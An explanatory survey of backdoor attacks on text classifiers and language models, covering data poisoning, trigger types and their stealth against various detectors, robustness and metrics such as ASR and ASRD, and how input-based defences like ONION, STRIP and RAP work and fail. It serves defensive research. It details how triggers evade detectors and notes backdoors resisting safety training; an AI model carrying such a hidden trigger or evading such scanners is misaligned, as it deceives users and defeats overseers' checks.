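# Optimised text triggers and the limits of backdoor detection in language models

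## Text backdoors, triggers and the two places to look for them

A text backdoor is a hidden association inside a language model. When a chosen word, phrase or style, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives an output that an attacker picked in advance. On other inputs, it behaves as its users expect. Many security researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". The harm depends on what the model is used for. A filter may approve a toxic comment, and a large language model may leak data or stop following its safety training, two of the outcomes that *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists.

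Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, describes an experiment by Azizi and colleagues on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, a program that labels each review positive or negative. They inserted the word "screenplay" into some of the negative reviews in the training data and changed the labels of those reviews to positive. After training, the classifier still labelled a review negative, with 91% confidence, when it called its film graceless and devoid of merit. When "screenplay" was added to the same sentence, the classifier labelled it positive, with 95% confidence.

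### How the backdoor gets in, and why testing misses it

The altered reviews are poisoned data, and "positive" is the target label, the output that the attacker ties to the trigger. Ordinary training does the rest. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, write the attacker's goal as a single minimisation, which in simplified form is

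$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{clean}} L(f(x;\theta),\,y)\;+\sum_{(x^*,t)\in D_{poison}} L(f(x^*;\theta),\,t)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), f(x; θ) is the model's output on text x, and L is the loss, a penalty for a wrong output. The first sum pushes the model towards the right label y on clean text. The second pushes it towards the target label t on x*, a text that contains the trigger. The model can do both with little conflict as long as the trigger is rare in normal writing.

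Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. In an early demonstration, *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) poisoned 1% of the training data for a film-review classifier and reached an ASR of about 95%, with little effect on its normal performance. ASR can mislead if it includes inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target is "positive" and half of the test reviews are positive, a classifier with no backdoor will still label about half of the triggered reviews "positive", giving it an ASR near 50%. For this reason, some researchers count only inputs whose true label differs from the target, a variant that Sheng and colleagues call the label flip rate.

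Someone who receives the classifier will normally check it on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. Almost none of these contain the trigger, so the check measures clean accuracy, which the attacker worked to preserve. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* that a good score on this check lowers the user's suspicion.

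"Screenplay" is a slightly awkward trigger in this respect because honest reviewers use the word too. Suppose one negative review in fifty contains it, and the backdoor makes the model label all such reviews positive. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, accuracy would fall by one percentage point, which anyone would attribute to ordinary error. With a rarer word, the loss would be too small to measure.

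### From inserted sentences to syntax and style

Backdoor attacks spread from image models to text models. In 2017 the paper *BadNets* described image classifiers that did well on test data but mislabelled a stop sign with a small visual mark on it. Dai and Chen adapted the attack to text, using a whole sentence as the trigger and placing it where it would fit the context. Rare-word triggers, often assumed to be the original form, came slightly later. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) dates the use of short, meaningless letter combinations to work by Kurita and colleagues in 2020.

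In 2021 Qi and colleagues used a grammatical template as the trigger, paraphrasing each poisoned sentence to fit it instead of inserting words. Writing style can also be a trigger, with the whole text rewritten in a chosen register. These triggers have no fixed wording, so they can't be found by searching for out-of-place words. According to the 2024 paper, ONION, an early defence that removes words that make a text look improbable, works well against inserted triggers but poorly against syntactic ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* also lists semantic patterns as possible triggers for large language models.

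### Who controls what

Attackers have two main ways in, and they leave the defender with different things to examine.

One way to plant a backdoor is to contribute poisoned data to somebody else's training. Dai and Chen assumed an attacker who doesn't know the model's structure or training algorithm and controls only a small amount of the data. If a model trains on text from the open web, anyone who publishes a page could contribute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that such attacks may be easier than people had expected, because the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of samples rather than a fixed share of the corpus. It also notes that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model.

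In practice, that advantage shrinks as the dataset grows. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that the developer of a modern system almost certainly cannot validate every training sample. This is the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams in the programme competed to detect backdoors in models that government evaluators had built for the purpose. The evaluators produced 19,264 models over the programme's life, roughly half of them with trojans.

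The other way to insert a backdoor is to publish a finished model that contains one. The attacker then controls the data and the training procedure, and can also edit the weights directly. An attacker could also change the network's architecture, though Reese and colleagues think a buyer would detect this more easily by comparing the network definition with well-known published designs. The attacker's main uncertainty is what happens after the download. Users often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and the attacker has to build a backdoor that survives this without knowing the data or the method. TrojAI concentrated on published models because many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were made.

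| Situation | What the attacker controls | What the defender has |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data in another party's training | Some training examples, usually with their labels | The training data, the weights, the outputs and the incoming text |
| Published model, downloaded by the user | Training data, training procedure and weights, up to publication | The weights, the outputs and the incoming text, but seldom the training data |
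| Published model, reached only through an online interface | Training data, training procedure and weights | The outputs and the incoming text |

It is hard to know how often any of this happens outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues report that most disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts, and that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Part of their evidence is that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack when run on models in public repositories. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search can only rule out backdoors that those detectors are able to find.

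### Adversarial examples and natural trojans

A model that nobody has tampered with can still fail in backdoor-like ways. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker changes only the input, not the training data or weights. Sheng and colleagues add that an adversarial change normally varies from one input to the next, whereas a backdoor has one trigger, fixed in advance, that works across many inputs.

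The second difference is less firm than the first, because researchers have also found universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on a large share of inputs. From the outside, these look very much like triggers. Reese and colleagues describe the resemblance as a persistent nuisance in TrojAI. The evaluators trained their models to be as accurate as possible and to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, so that the teams' detectors would not simply flag weak models, but false alarms remained a major problem.

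Natural trojans are even more like real backdoors, because they are shortcuts that work like triggers, though the model learned them by accident from clean data. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) traces them to strong input patterns that happen to occur with one label in the training set. Milder versions are common. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a simple classifier fitted to film reviews gave large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", and also to "animated" and "spielberg". The paper counts a word's link to a label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label, which rules out a director's surname such as "spielberg".

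Most such shortcuts shift a model's prediction only slightly, but some do far more. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took a sentiment model from the internet that showed no sign of poisoning. They found that the single word "tomatoes" could flip its predictions on 90% of the test samples in two film-review datasets. They also examined 56 normally trained models and found at least one natural backdoor in every one, 315 in all. Fourteen of these were language models, and most of the others were image classifiers. Existing scanners, built for injected backdoors, found at most 65 of the natural ones.

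Reese and colleagues are more reserved. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies intent and there is none here, and they doubt that accidental triggers are usually as strong as planted ones. In one TrojAI round on traffic-sign images, the evaluators searched for small patches that would act as triggers. After they excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger's behaviour, none of the comparable patches exceeded an ASR of 80%, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, report an accidental patch covering 0.9% of the image that succeeded on about 94% of a standard image test set. The TrojAI models had been adversarially trained, which may explain some of the gap, although Tao and colleagues cite work in which such training did little to remove backdoors. Both results are for images and are weak evidence about text,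 and Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in large language models.

In practice, backdoor detectors have trouble with clean models that resemble backdoored ones. In a TrojAI round on sentiment classifiers, at least half of the competing teams' best detectors misjudged 36 of the 252 clean models. Half of those 36 had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets used in the round. The evaluators could not determine whether the models had learned real shortcuts from the grocery reviews or the reviews were just unlike the data the teams had used to develop their detectors.

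### Two kinds of detector

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the text or in the model. An input-based detector decides whether a single input carries a trigger. It can screen incoming text while the model is in use, and developers who hold the training data can use it to screen that data too. A model-based detector decides whether a model contains a backdoor without having seen the trigger, so it can run before deployment. Cheng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "sample inspection" and "model inspection", though they also include methods that repair a model or clean up a text.

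The two kinds of detector suit different situations. An input-based detector is given the trigger, if there is one, but it cannot warn the user of a downloaded model until a triggered text arrives. A model-based detector can warn the user earlier, but it has to search for a trigger that could be almost anything. Natural trojans are also more of a problem for it, because finding a word that behaves like a trigger does not establish that somebody put it there.

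Both draw on a few basic quantities:

- **Perplexity** measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For N words it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i in its context; a perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.
- An **embedding** is the list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a text, and items that the model treats alike tend to lie close together. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, show that accidental shortcuts pull unrelated words into the same neighbourhood.
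- A **gradient** gives the direction and rate at which an output or a loss changes when one nudges the numbers behind it. In an image one can nudge the pixels themselves, but there is no word slightly to the left of "screenplay", which makes a gradient-guided search for triggers harder in text.

Input-based detectors are usually scored on two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it refuses. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second, so neither rate means much without the other. A detector with a false rejection rate of 5% would refuse 500 of every 10,000 clean reviews.

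Studies of model-based detectors more often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. TrojAI adopted AUC as its main measure after teams had worked hard to calibrate their probabilities for an earlier measure, which penalised confident mistakes very heavily. AUC makes that calibration unnecessary, but it averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show the error rates at the single threshold a buyer must pick to accept or refuse a model.

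## What it means for a trigger to be stealthy or robust

A trigger is stealthy only with respect to an observer, meaning a person or program that examines the text or the model. Researchers don't always name the observer. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls style and syntax triggers "stealthy" and inserted words "unstealthy", on the grounds that inserted words make a sentence less fluent. That is a good reason if the observer measures fluency, but an observer that counts words may reach the opposite conclusion. For each attack, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) separately records whether the designers thought about avoiding detection and whether they tested if people or an algorithm could detect the poison.

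"Robust" is just as slippery, because researchers apply it to triggers, to backdoors and to detectors.

### Five observers

*BITE* (2022) splits a human reader's judgement of whether a text looks normal into four parts: how natural the text reads, how suspicious it looks among clean training examples, how much of the original meaning it keeps, and whether its label still fits. Only someone who reviews the training data can check the label, and a glowing review labelled "negative" will look wrong to them however well it is written.

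A language model can score fluency, usually as perplexity. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that filters that remove words, such as ONION, are more likely to catch text with high perplexity. Researchers also count grammar errors and measure how much a poisoned text differs from the original. Wencong You lists these measures in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Natural Language Processing* and concludes that each often captures only a limited aspect of the poisoned data.

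Searching for words tied to one label requires the training data but no model. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares the labels of texts containing a given word with those of the whole training set, and flags words with an extreme imbalance as suspected triggers. The same method works for grammatical paths, which run from the top of a sentence's parse tree down to a word's part of speech. An attacker can hardly avoid creating some imbalance of this kind, because the model learns the backdoor from it.

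Triggered texts may sit close together in the victim model's embeddings even if their wording looks innocent. An observer can detect this only by running a set of texts, some of them triggered, through the trained model.

A scanner that has only the model's weights has a harder task, because it has no triggered text to examine. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner of this kind that they built at Microsoft. It gets the model to reproduce training examples, then searches the output for strings that affect the model the way triggers tend to.

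### Four triggers in front of them

The table shows how four kinds of trigger fare against these observers. Direct tests support most of the entries for the first three triggers, but several entries in the last row and last column are inferred from how the detectors work.

| Trigger | Human reader | Fluency score | Word-label search | Internal representations | Weights-only scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
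| Rare token | Easy to notice | Odd word by word, but little effect on the whole text | Found | Found by some detectors | Found in tests |
| Everyday phrase | Passes if it suits the context | Mostly passes | Found, at some cost in clean texts | Found by some detectors | Probably findable |
| Sentence structure | A single text can pass | Passes | Found on most datasets | Depends on detector and dataset | No fixed string to find |
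| Topic | Passes | Passes | Possible if the outputs are labels | Little help so far | Weak signal |

Much of the evidence comes from He and colleagues, who poisoned 20% of the training data for classifiers of film reviews, offensive posts, news and question-answer pairs. Their triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence and a sentence structure.

A person will usually spot a meaningless letter combination, but fluency scores catch it less consistently. Of the attacks compared in *Punctuation Matters!* (2023), inserting rare words scored best on automatic measures of fluency, grammar and similarity, probably because it changes so little of each text. A score for the whole text averages over all its words, so one odd token may barely change it, whereas ONION examines words one at a time.

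In He and colleagues' experiments, models still learned the rare-word backdoor even after ONION had cleaned the training data, with an ASR of at least 99.8%. This is surprising given ONION's reputation for catching inserted words, but a backdoor can form from whatever poisoned texts a filter misses. On the news data, another filter caught 92% of the texts with the sentence-structure trigger, yet the resulting model still had an ASR of 99.5%.

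The word-label search caught every example poisoned with rare words in all four datasets and wrongly removed at most 3.6% of the clean ones. When He and colleagues searched for suspicious grammatical paths instead of words, they missed between 49% and 84% of the same poisoned examples. Methods that use internal representations had mixed results. A clustering method missed none of the rare-word examples in the question-answer data but missed all of them in the offensive-language data. A detector called DAN, which compares each text with clean samples, missed at most 1.1% on any dataset.

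The inserted sentence is the closest of these triggers to an everyday phrase. Its ASR stayed at 98.8% or higher under ONION, but the word-label search again caught every example. On film reviews, the search also discarded 24.6% of the clean texts, probably because the sentence contains common words and the search discards every text that has both a suspect word and the suspect label. A weights-only scanner should be able to recover a fixed phrase if the model memorised it, but models also regurgitate ordinary phrases for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

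Shen and colleagues would call a sentence structure a stealthy trigger, and it is stealthy against ONION, with the ASR staying at 94.4% or higher. Yet the plain word search, which ignores grammar, missed at most 1.2% of the examples on three datasets and 25.9% on news, presumably because texts forced into one template also share some vocabulary. DAN missed 80.9% of the examples on film reviews but at most 2.4% elsewhere, while clustering did very well on film reviews but missed 99.2% on news. Microsoft's scanner reconstructs triggers as short sequences of tokens, and a sentence structure has no fixed sequence to reconstruct.

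A trigger's stealth also depends on how much of the training set is poisoned. With the same sentence structure as the trigger in the question-answer data, clustering missed 2.6% of the poisoned examples when they made up 20% of the training set, and 99.3% when they made up 1%. The share that DAN missed rose from 2.4% to 71.8%, while the word search missed less than 1% throughout. A claim that a trigger is stealthy therefore needs to include the detector, the dataset and the amount of poison.

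When the trigger is a topic, the input may contain nothing unusual for a human reader or a fluency score to detect. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert a name or sentence chosen by the attacker whenever a user asks for a certain task, such as a short verse. In a classifier, a search for words associated with a particular label might still find the topic's vocabulary, but a generative model writes free text, so there are no labels to compare against. The paper also found that attention and hidden states were no better than the model's outputs for locating the poisoned task.

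Scanning a model's weights for a trigger that is a topic has gone poorly so far. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it asked about the books in a normal tone. The experiment used a simpler sampling method than Microsoft's scanner does, so it tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

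An observer who also has the clean base model has a better chance of detecting a backdoor. Sun and colleagues compare the two models' outputs task by task. Across 216 poisoned models, they report that detection tracked attack success, with few false alarms on clean models. Their method assumes that the auditor's list of tasks includes the poisoned one.

### Three properties called robustness

A trigger is robust to rewording if a paraphrased or misspelled version still activates the backdoor. A backdoor is robust to further training if it persists after a user fine-tunes the model. A detector is robust to an adaptive attacker if it still works when the attacker knows the detector and designs the backdoor to evade it.

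Persistence under training is a matter of degree. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. When the researchers continued training on clean data, the ASR slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, and in one comparison the backdoor that faded faster at first was later the stronger of the two. They had only three such cases and declined to generalise from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors resisted standard safety training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

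Detectors also need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade them. Sun et al. included twelve models with such attacks in their evaluation. He et al. designed their searches around known triggers and expect defenders to need new features as attacks change. They are somewhat reassured that their word search caught a trigger it was not designed to find.

A backdoor can have one of the three properties without the others. For example, a backdoor that responds only to one exact string could still survive a great deal of fine-tuning. "Trigger robustness" refers only to how far someone can reword the trigger and still activate the backdoor. Its opposite is trigger specificity, where little or nothing besides the exact trigger works. The definitions don't settle whether making a trigger more robust makes it less stealthy.

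### Measuring trigger robustness

The natural measure for text is the share of near variants that still activate the backdoor. One builds a set V of altered triggers, puts each into many clean texts, and averages the results:

$$R=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathrm{ASR}(v)$$

ASR(v) is the attack success rate with variant v in place of the original trigger. R ranges from 0, where no variant ever activates the backdoor, to 1, where every variant always does. Suppose V has 20 variants: five with synonyms, five with reordered words, five with a missing word and five with a misspelling. If 12 of them always activate the backdoor and eight never do, R is 0.6.

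The results for each kind of change are more informative than the average. In that example, the backdoor might tolerate every change except synonyms and a few misspellings, or it might moderately tolerate all four kinds. V also has to suit the trigger. A sentence structure already tolerates a complete change of vocabulary, and its near variants are other, similar structures. An R of 0.6 therefore describes a different amount of tolerance for a phrase than for a sentence structure.

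Published tests each cover only part of what makes a trigger stealthy or robust. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a multi-token trigger, from none of its tokens to all of them, on models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, a Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates once three or more tokens were present, and Phi models were less susceptible. Some models depended on one particular token (in one case a punctuation mark), while others responded to strings with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. According to Microsoft's own plain-language account, partial or corrupted triggers can work "at high rates", which fits the Gemma and Llama results better than the Phi results.

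*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that triggers were much more specific. The attack success rate on film reviews was 99.23% with a full three-word phrase, but only 20.94% with just one of the words. Keeping more of a longer trigger could raise the rate. The paper contrasts this with image classifiers, where part of a trigger often works quite well.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models tolerated large changes to the trigger: entirely different trigger words could also draw harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, training a model on harmful answers may weaken its refusals in general, so some of those responses may have little to do with any trigger. Asking the same harmful questions without a trigger would help to separate the two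 effects.

The near-constant-poison experiments made roughly that comparison. They measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model behaves normally (1 minus the activation rate for those variants). It stayed high both for the language switch and for a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. For the harmful-request backdoor, the training data also contained harmful questions without the trigger, each followed by a refusal.

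Those counterexamples may well explain the specificity, and an experiment with images supports this explanation. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger for a face-recognition model. Only one of 15 other pairs ever activated the backdoor. The clean training data included three people in ordinary glasses. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. If text models behave similarly, a trigger's robustness depends on what else was in the training data and can't be determined from the trigger alone.

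### Accidental activation

A trigger that tolerates variation may also activate the backdoor for people who have never heard of it. This false activation can happen when an ordinary user types the exact trigger, as an honest reviewer might type "screenplay", or something close enough to it. The survey by You describes one measure of the risk, the false triggered rate, which is the ASR on texts that contain a false trigger. Cheng and colleagues recommend it for triggers that combine several words, because some of the words may be enough to activate the backdoor.

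How often a backdoor misfires depends on how often users type variants of the trigger, as well as on how robust the trigger is. Suppose a model receives a million messages a day, and 50 of them contain a near variant of the trigger. If the variants work 60% of the time, the backdoor misfires about 30 times a day. A meaningless string could have just as many working variants and never misfire, because nobody types anything like it.

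Longer triggers help the attacker by reducing accidental activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) found that backdoors with one-word triggers activated on about 1% of general-purpose queries, and those with longer combinations on far fewer. Even 1% would be conspicuous in a busy service. The 2020 image paper notes that accidental activations can make a model's owner suspicious, possibly before the model is in use. In its experiments, more than half of 26 other accessories activated the bandana-triggered backdoor over 50% of the time.

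Topic triggers need a different standard. In the attacks that Sun and colleagues study, the intended victims are ordinary users who unknowingly activate the backdoor when they ask for the poisoned task, so only activations outside the chosen topic count as false.

### How much of the attack success rate belongs to the trigger

ASR can overstate a backdoor's effect, especially with style and syntax triggers. To apply such a trigger, the attacker has to rewrite the whole text, and the rewriting alone may make a classifier fail. A film review in biblical English could confuse a model that nobody has tampered with, and that mistake would still count as a success for the backdoor.

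Shen and colleagues proposed a correction in 2022, the attack success rate difference, or ASRD. One trains a second model on clean data, runs both models on the same triggered texts, and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{ASRD}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}$$

The ASRD formula takes the absolute value of the difference, which doesn't matter as long as the backdoored model has the higher rate. Suppose an attacker rewrites 200 negative reviews and the backdoored model labels 180 of them positive, for an ASR of 90%. If a clean model labels 130 of the same rewritten reviews positive, its rate is 65% and the ASRD is 25 percentage points, so most of the apparent success would have happened without a backdoor.

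The table gives some of Shen and colleagues' results for BERT, a small language model from 2018 that was then a standard choice for classification. All figures are percentages, except the ASRD, which is in percentage points.

| Trigger | Texts | Clean model | Backdoored model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Film reviews | 8.9 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| Rare words | Offensive posts | 8.2 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
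| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5 | 98.2 | 72.7 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive posts | 3.8 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| Sentence structure | News | 6.0 | 94.1 | 88.1 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 80.0 | 94.7 | 14.7 |
| Biblical style | News | 83.3 | 97.6 | 14.4 |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.6 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

The objection holds for style. Across four styles and three small models, the ASRD never exceeded 18 points, and on hate speech it was always below 5. Shen and colleagues write that the trigger is not the main reason for the high ASR of either attack, but their own figures don't support this for syntax. The syntax trigger does have a problem on film reviews, especially with the LSTM, an older type of network, where the clean model's rate was 47.6%. On the other two datasets, it did about as well as rare words after the correction.

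Shen and colleagues found two causes for the clean model's mistakes. Some rewritten texts were unlike anything in the training data, including 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry, according to a perplexity test. Other rewrites changed the meaning, so that a negative review became positive and the "wrong" label was right. They give examples of this but no count. The clean model gave the target label to 79.5% of the poetry reviews, so the unusual texts can't account for most of the effect. Texts that belonged to the target class from the start may also have contributed, because the paper's definition of ASR does not exclude them. ASRD at least cancels that error, because it affects both models.

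ASRD can never exceed 100 minus the clean model's rate, so even a strong backdoor gets a low ASRD if the rewriting alone causes most of the errors. On film reviews in biblical style, a backdoor could have added at most 20 points, and this one added 14.7. If the backdoored model repeated all the clean model's mistakes, it also flipped about three quarters of the texts that the clean model had got right. The low ASRD means that the attacker hardly needed a backdoor for these reviews, but the backdoor was not necessarily weak.

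These are old results on small classifiers. A current language model may cope better with biblical English, and a current paraphrasing tool may do less harm to the meaning, so the clean model's rate could well be lower now. It is still worth measuring, but later work adopted the correction only in part. He and colleagues measured the same quantity in 2023 under another name and used it as a floor for judging defences. On film reviews with rare words, their filter cut the ASR to 9.0%, exactly the clean model's rate, so there was no backdoor left to remove.

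You's survey still measures effectiveness by plain ASR and clean accuracy. Cheng and colleagues warn that rewriting can change a text's meaning and cause the attack to be overestimated, but they address this with a separate similarity score. The label flip rate, which they list as a measure of effectiveness in classification, still counts texts that any model would misclassify. In text generation, Sun and colleagues apply similar logic when they disregard any suspicious phrase that the base model also produces.

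A clean rate from one paper can't replace a missing one in another. For the sentence-structure trigger on the same collection of offensive posts, Shen and colleagues' clean BERT model gave the target label to 3.8% of the texts, while He and colleagues' gave it to 59.0%. A different target label or different paraphrases could explain the gap. The attack's ASR is above 99% in both papers, but its ASRD is 95 points in Shen and colleagues' paper and 41 in He and colleagues'.

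## How detectors that read inputs decide

An input-based detector scores each text and compares the score with a threshold. The defender usually has clean texts but no triggered ones, so the detector's designers have to assume how triggered texts differ, and the defender has to set the threshold using only clean texts. If a trigger doesn't fit the assumption, by chance or because an attacker chose it with the score in mind, moving the threshold may do more harm to clean texts than to the attack.

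### Words that don't fit

ONION assumes that the trigger is an inserted word that doesn't belong in its sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, based this on the attacks known at the time, nearly all of which inserted text without regard to context. ONION uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to compute the perplexity p₀ of the incoming text. It then deletes one word at a time and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The score of word i is the fall in perplexity:

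$$s_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A large positive score means the text became much more predictable without word i. ONION deletes every word that scores above the threshold and passes the rest of the text to the classifier. Because ONION edits the text rather than rejecting it, a false alarm removes just a word or two of the user's text. The separate language model must be trustworthy, and *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) describes it as an external, clean GPT-2.

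Suppose a film review containing one odd word, the trigger, has a perplexity of 300, and deleting that word lowers it to 60. The word's score is the difference, 240. Deleting any other word leaves the trigger in place, so the perplexity stays near 300. If the other words score between −30 and 30, any threshold from 30 to just below 240 will remove only the trigger.

Now suppose the trigger is a fluent three-word phrase in a review with a perplexity of 80. When ONION deletes one word of the phrase, the other two remain and the text reads about as well as before, so the perplexity changes little and the three words score only 5, 3 and 2. To remove the whole phrase, the defender must set the threshold below 2, but many ordinary words score more than that. The table continues the example and shows how many words a clean 20-word review might lose.

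| Threshold | Odd word (score 240) | Phrase (scores 5, 3, 2) | Words lost from a clean 20-word review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Removed | Untouched | 0 |
| 4 | Removed | One word removed | 4 |
| 1 | Removed | All three removed | 8 |

A review that loses eight words could easily lose a "not" among them.

Qi and colleagues advise making the threshold as small as possible without hurting accuracy on clean validation texts. They tested this on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, with a rare word as the trigger. ONION removed the trigger from about three quarters of the triggered texts. ASR was 100% where the trigger survived and 18% where it didn't, or 38% overall. Clean texts lost 0.63 words on average, but clean accuracy fell by only 0.93 percentage points. Lowering the threshold more reduced the ASR and hardly affected clean accuracy. This is a better result than the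 invented example would suggest, apparently because a sentiment classifier can often do without a few words.

ONION slightly lowers accuracy on the clean texts it deletes words from. According to Qi and colleagues, the number of deleted words seems unrelated to accuracy, but in their breakdown the classifier was right on about 82% of the 524 clean texts that lost at least one word and 90% of the 1,297 that lost none. (The second figure is probably a misprint, because the published total only adds up if it is 93%.) Most of this gap must come from the texts themselves, because texts with rare words tend to be harder to classify. ONION leaves the 1,297 texts unchanged, so the overall fall of 0.93 points, about 17 texts, comes entirely from the 524, lowering accuracy on them by roughly 3 points.

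ONION does more harm in some tasks, such as toxicity detection, where the words that matter most are often rare and improbable, so it deletes insults along with triggers. An offensive post without its insults may look inoffensive, which is the label the attacker wanted.

### Predictions that barely move

A trigger that can override the rest of a text should go on doing so when the rest changes. *STRIP* (2019) used this idea for images, blending each incoming image with randomly chosen ones and measuring how the classifier's predictions varied. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted it to text. They made 100 copies of each incoming text and replaced 70% of the words in every copy with important words from other texts. The score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the predictions on the N copies:

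$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_{n,j}\,\log_2 y_{n,j}$$

y with subscripts n and j is the probability the classifier gives class j on copy n, and M is the number of classes. With two classes, a copy on which the classifier is split 50–50 contributes 1 bit before averaging, while a 99–1 split contributes about 0.08 bits. STRIP flags texts with a low H.

Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each copy, not whether the copies get different labels. A clean review whose copies received confident but conflicting labels would also get a low score. This may be partly why the method worked poorly at first on film reviews, which have only two classes. Taking the replacement words from reviews of the opposite class cut the false acceptance rate from 10.3% to 2.05%, at a false rejection rate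 of 3%.

STRIP's main weakness is that its word replacements can remove the trigger. Gao and colleagues used seven trigger words in each 100-word review and ten in each 150-word financial complaint. If 70% of the words are replaced at random, at least one of seven trigger words remains in about 92% of the copies. A single trigger word remains in only 30%, and the other copies are no different from scrambled clean texts. Replacing fewer words would preserve the trigger more often, but it would also leave more of each clean text intact, so predictions on clean texts would vary less too.

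*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes a single change to the text, which the defender calibrates in advance. Backdoor training makes triggered texts unusually resistant to added words, because the model has learned to give the target label whatever else the text contains. When Yang, Lin and colleagues inserted a rare-word trigger into strings of random words, the backdoored model still gave the target label 99.6% of the time.

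The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "positive" or "inoffensive", and a rare word r. The defender then adjusts the embedding of r, leaving the rest of the model alone, until adding r to a clean text lowers the probability of the protected label by at least a chosen amount. There is also an upper limit on the fall, because a very disruptive word might overcome the trigger as well. For every incoming text that gets the protected label, RAP adds r at the front, runs the classifier again and computes

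$$\delta(x)=p(x)-p(r+x)$$

where p is the probability of the protected label. To take invented numbers, a clean review might fall from 0.96 to 0.80 and a triggered one from 0.99 to 0.98. With a threshold of 0.05, RAP would accept the clean review (δ = 0.16) and flag the triggered one (δ = 0.01).

The calibration uses only clean texts, so it does not guarantee that a triggered text will resist r. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable r exists under certain conditions, including that the trigger works on practically any input. A backdoor weakened by fine-tuning may not meet that condition, and published results for RAP after fine-tuning disagree. Yang and colleagues found false acceptance rates between 0% and 8.9% at a false rejection rate of about 1%.

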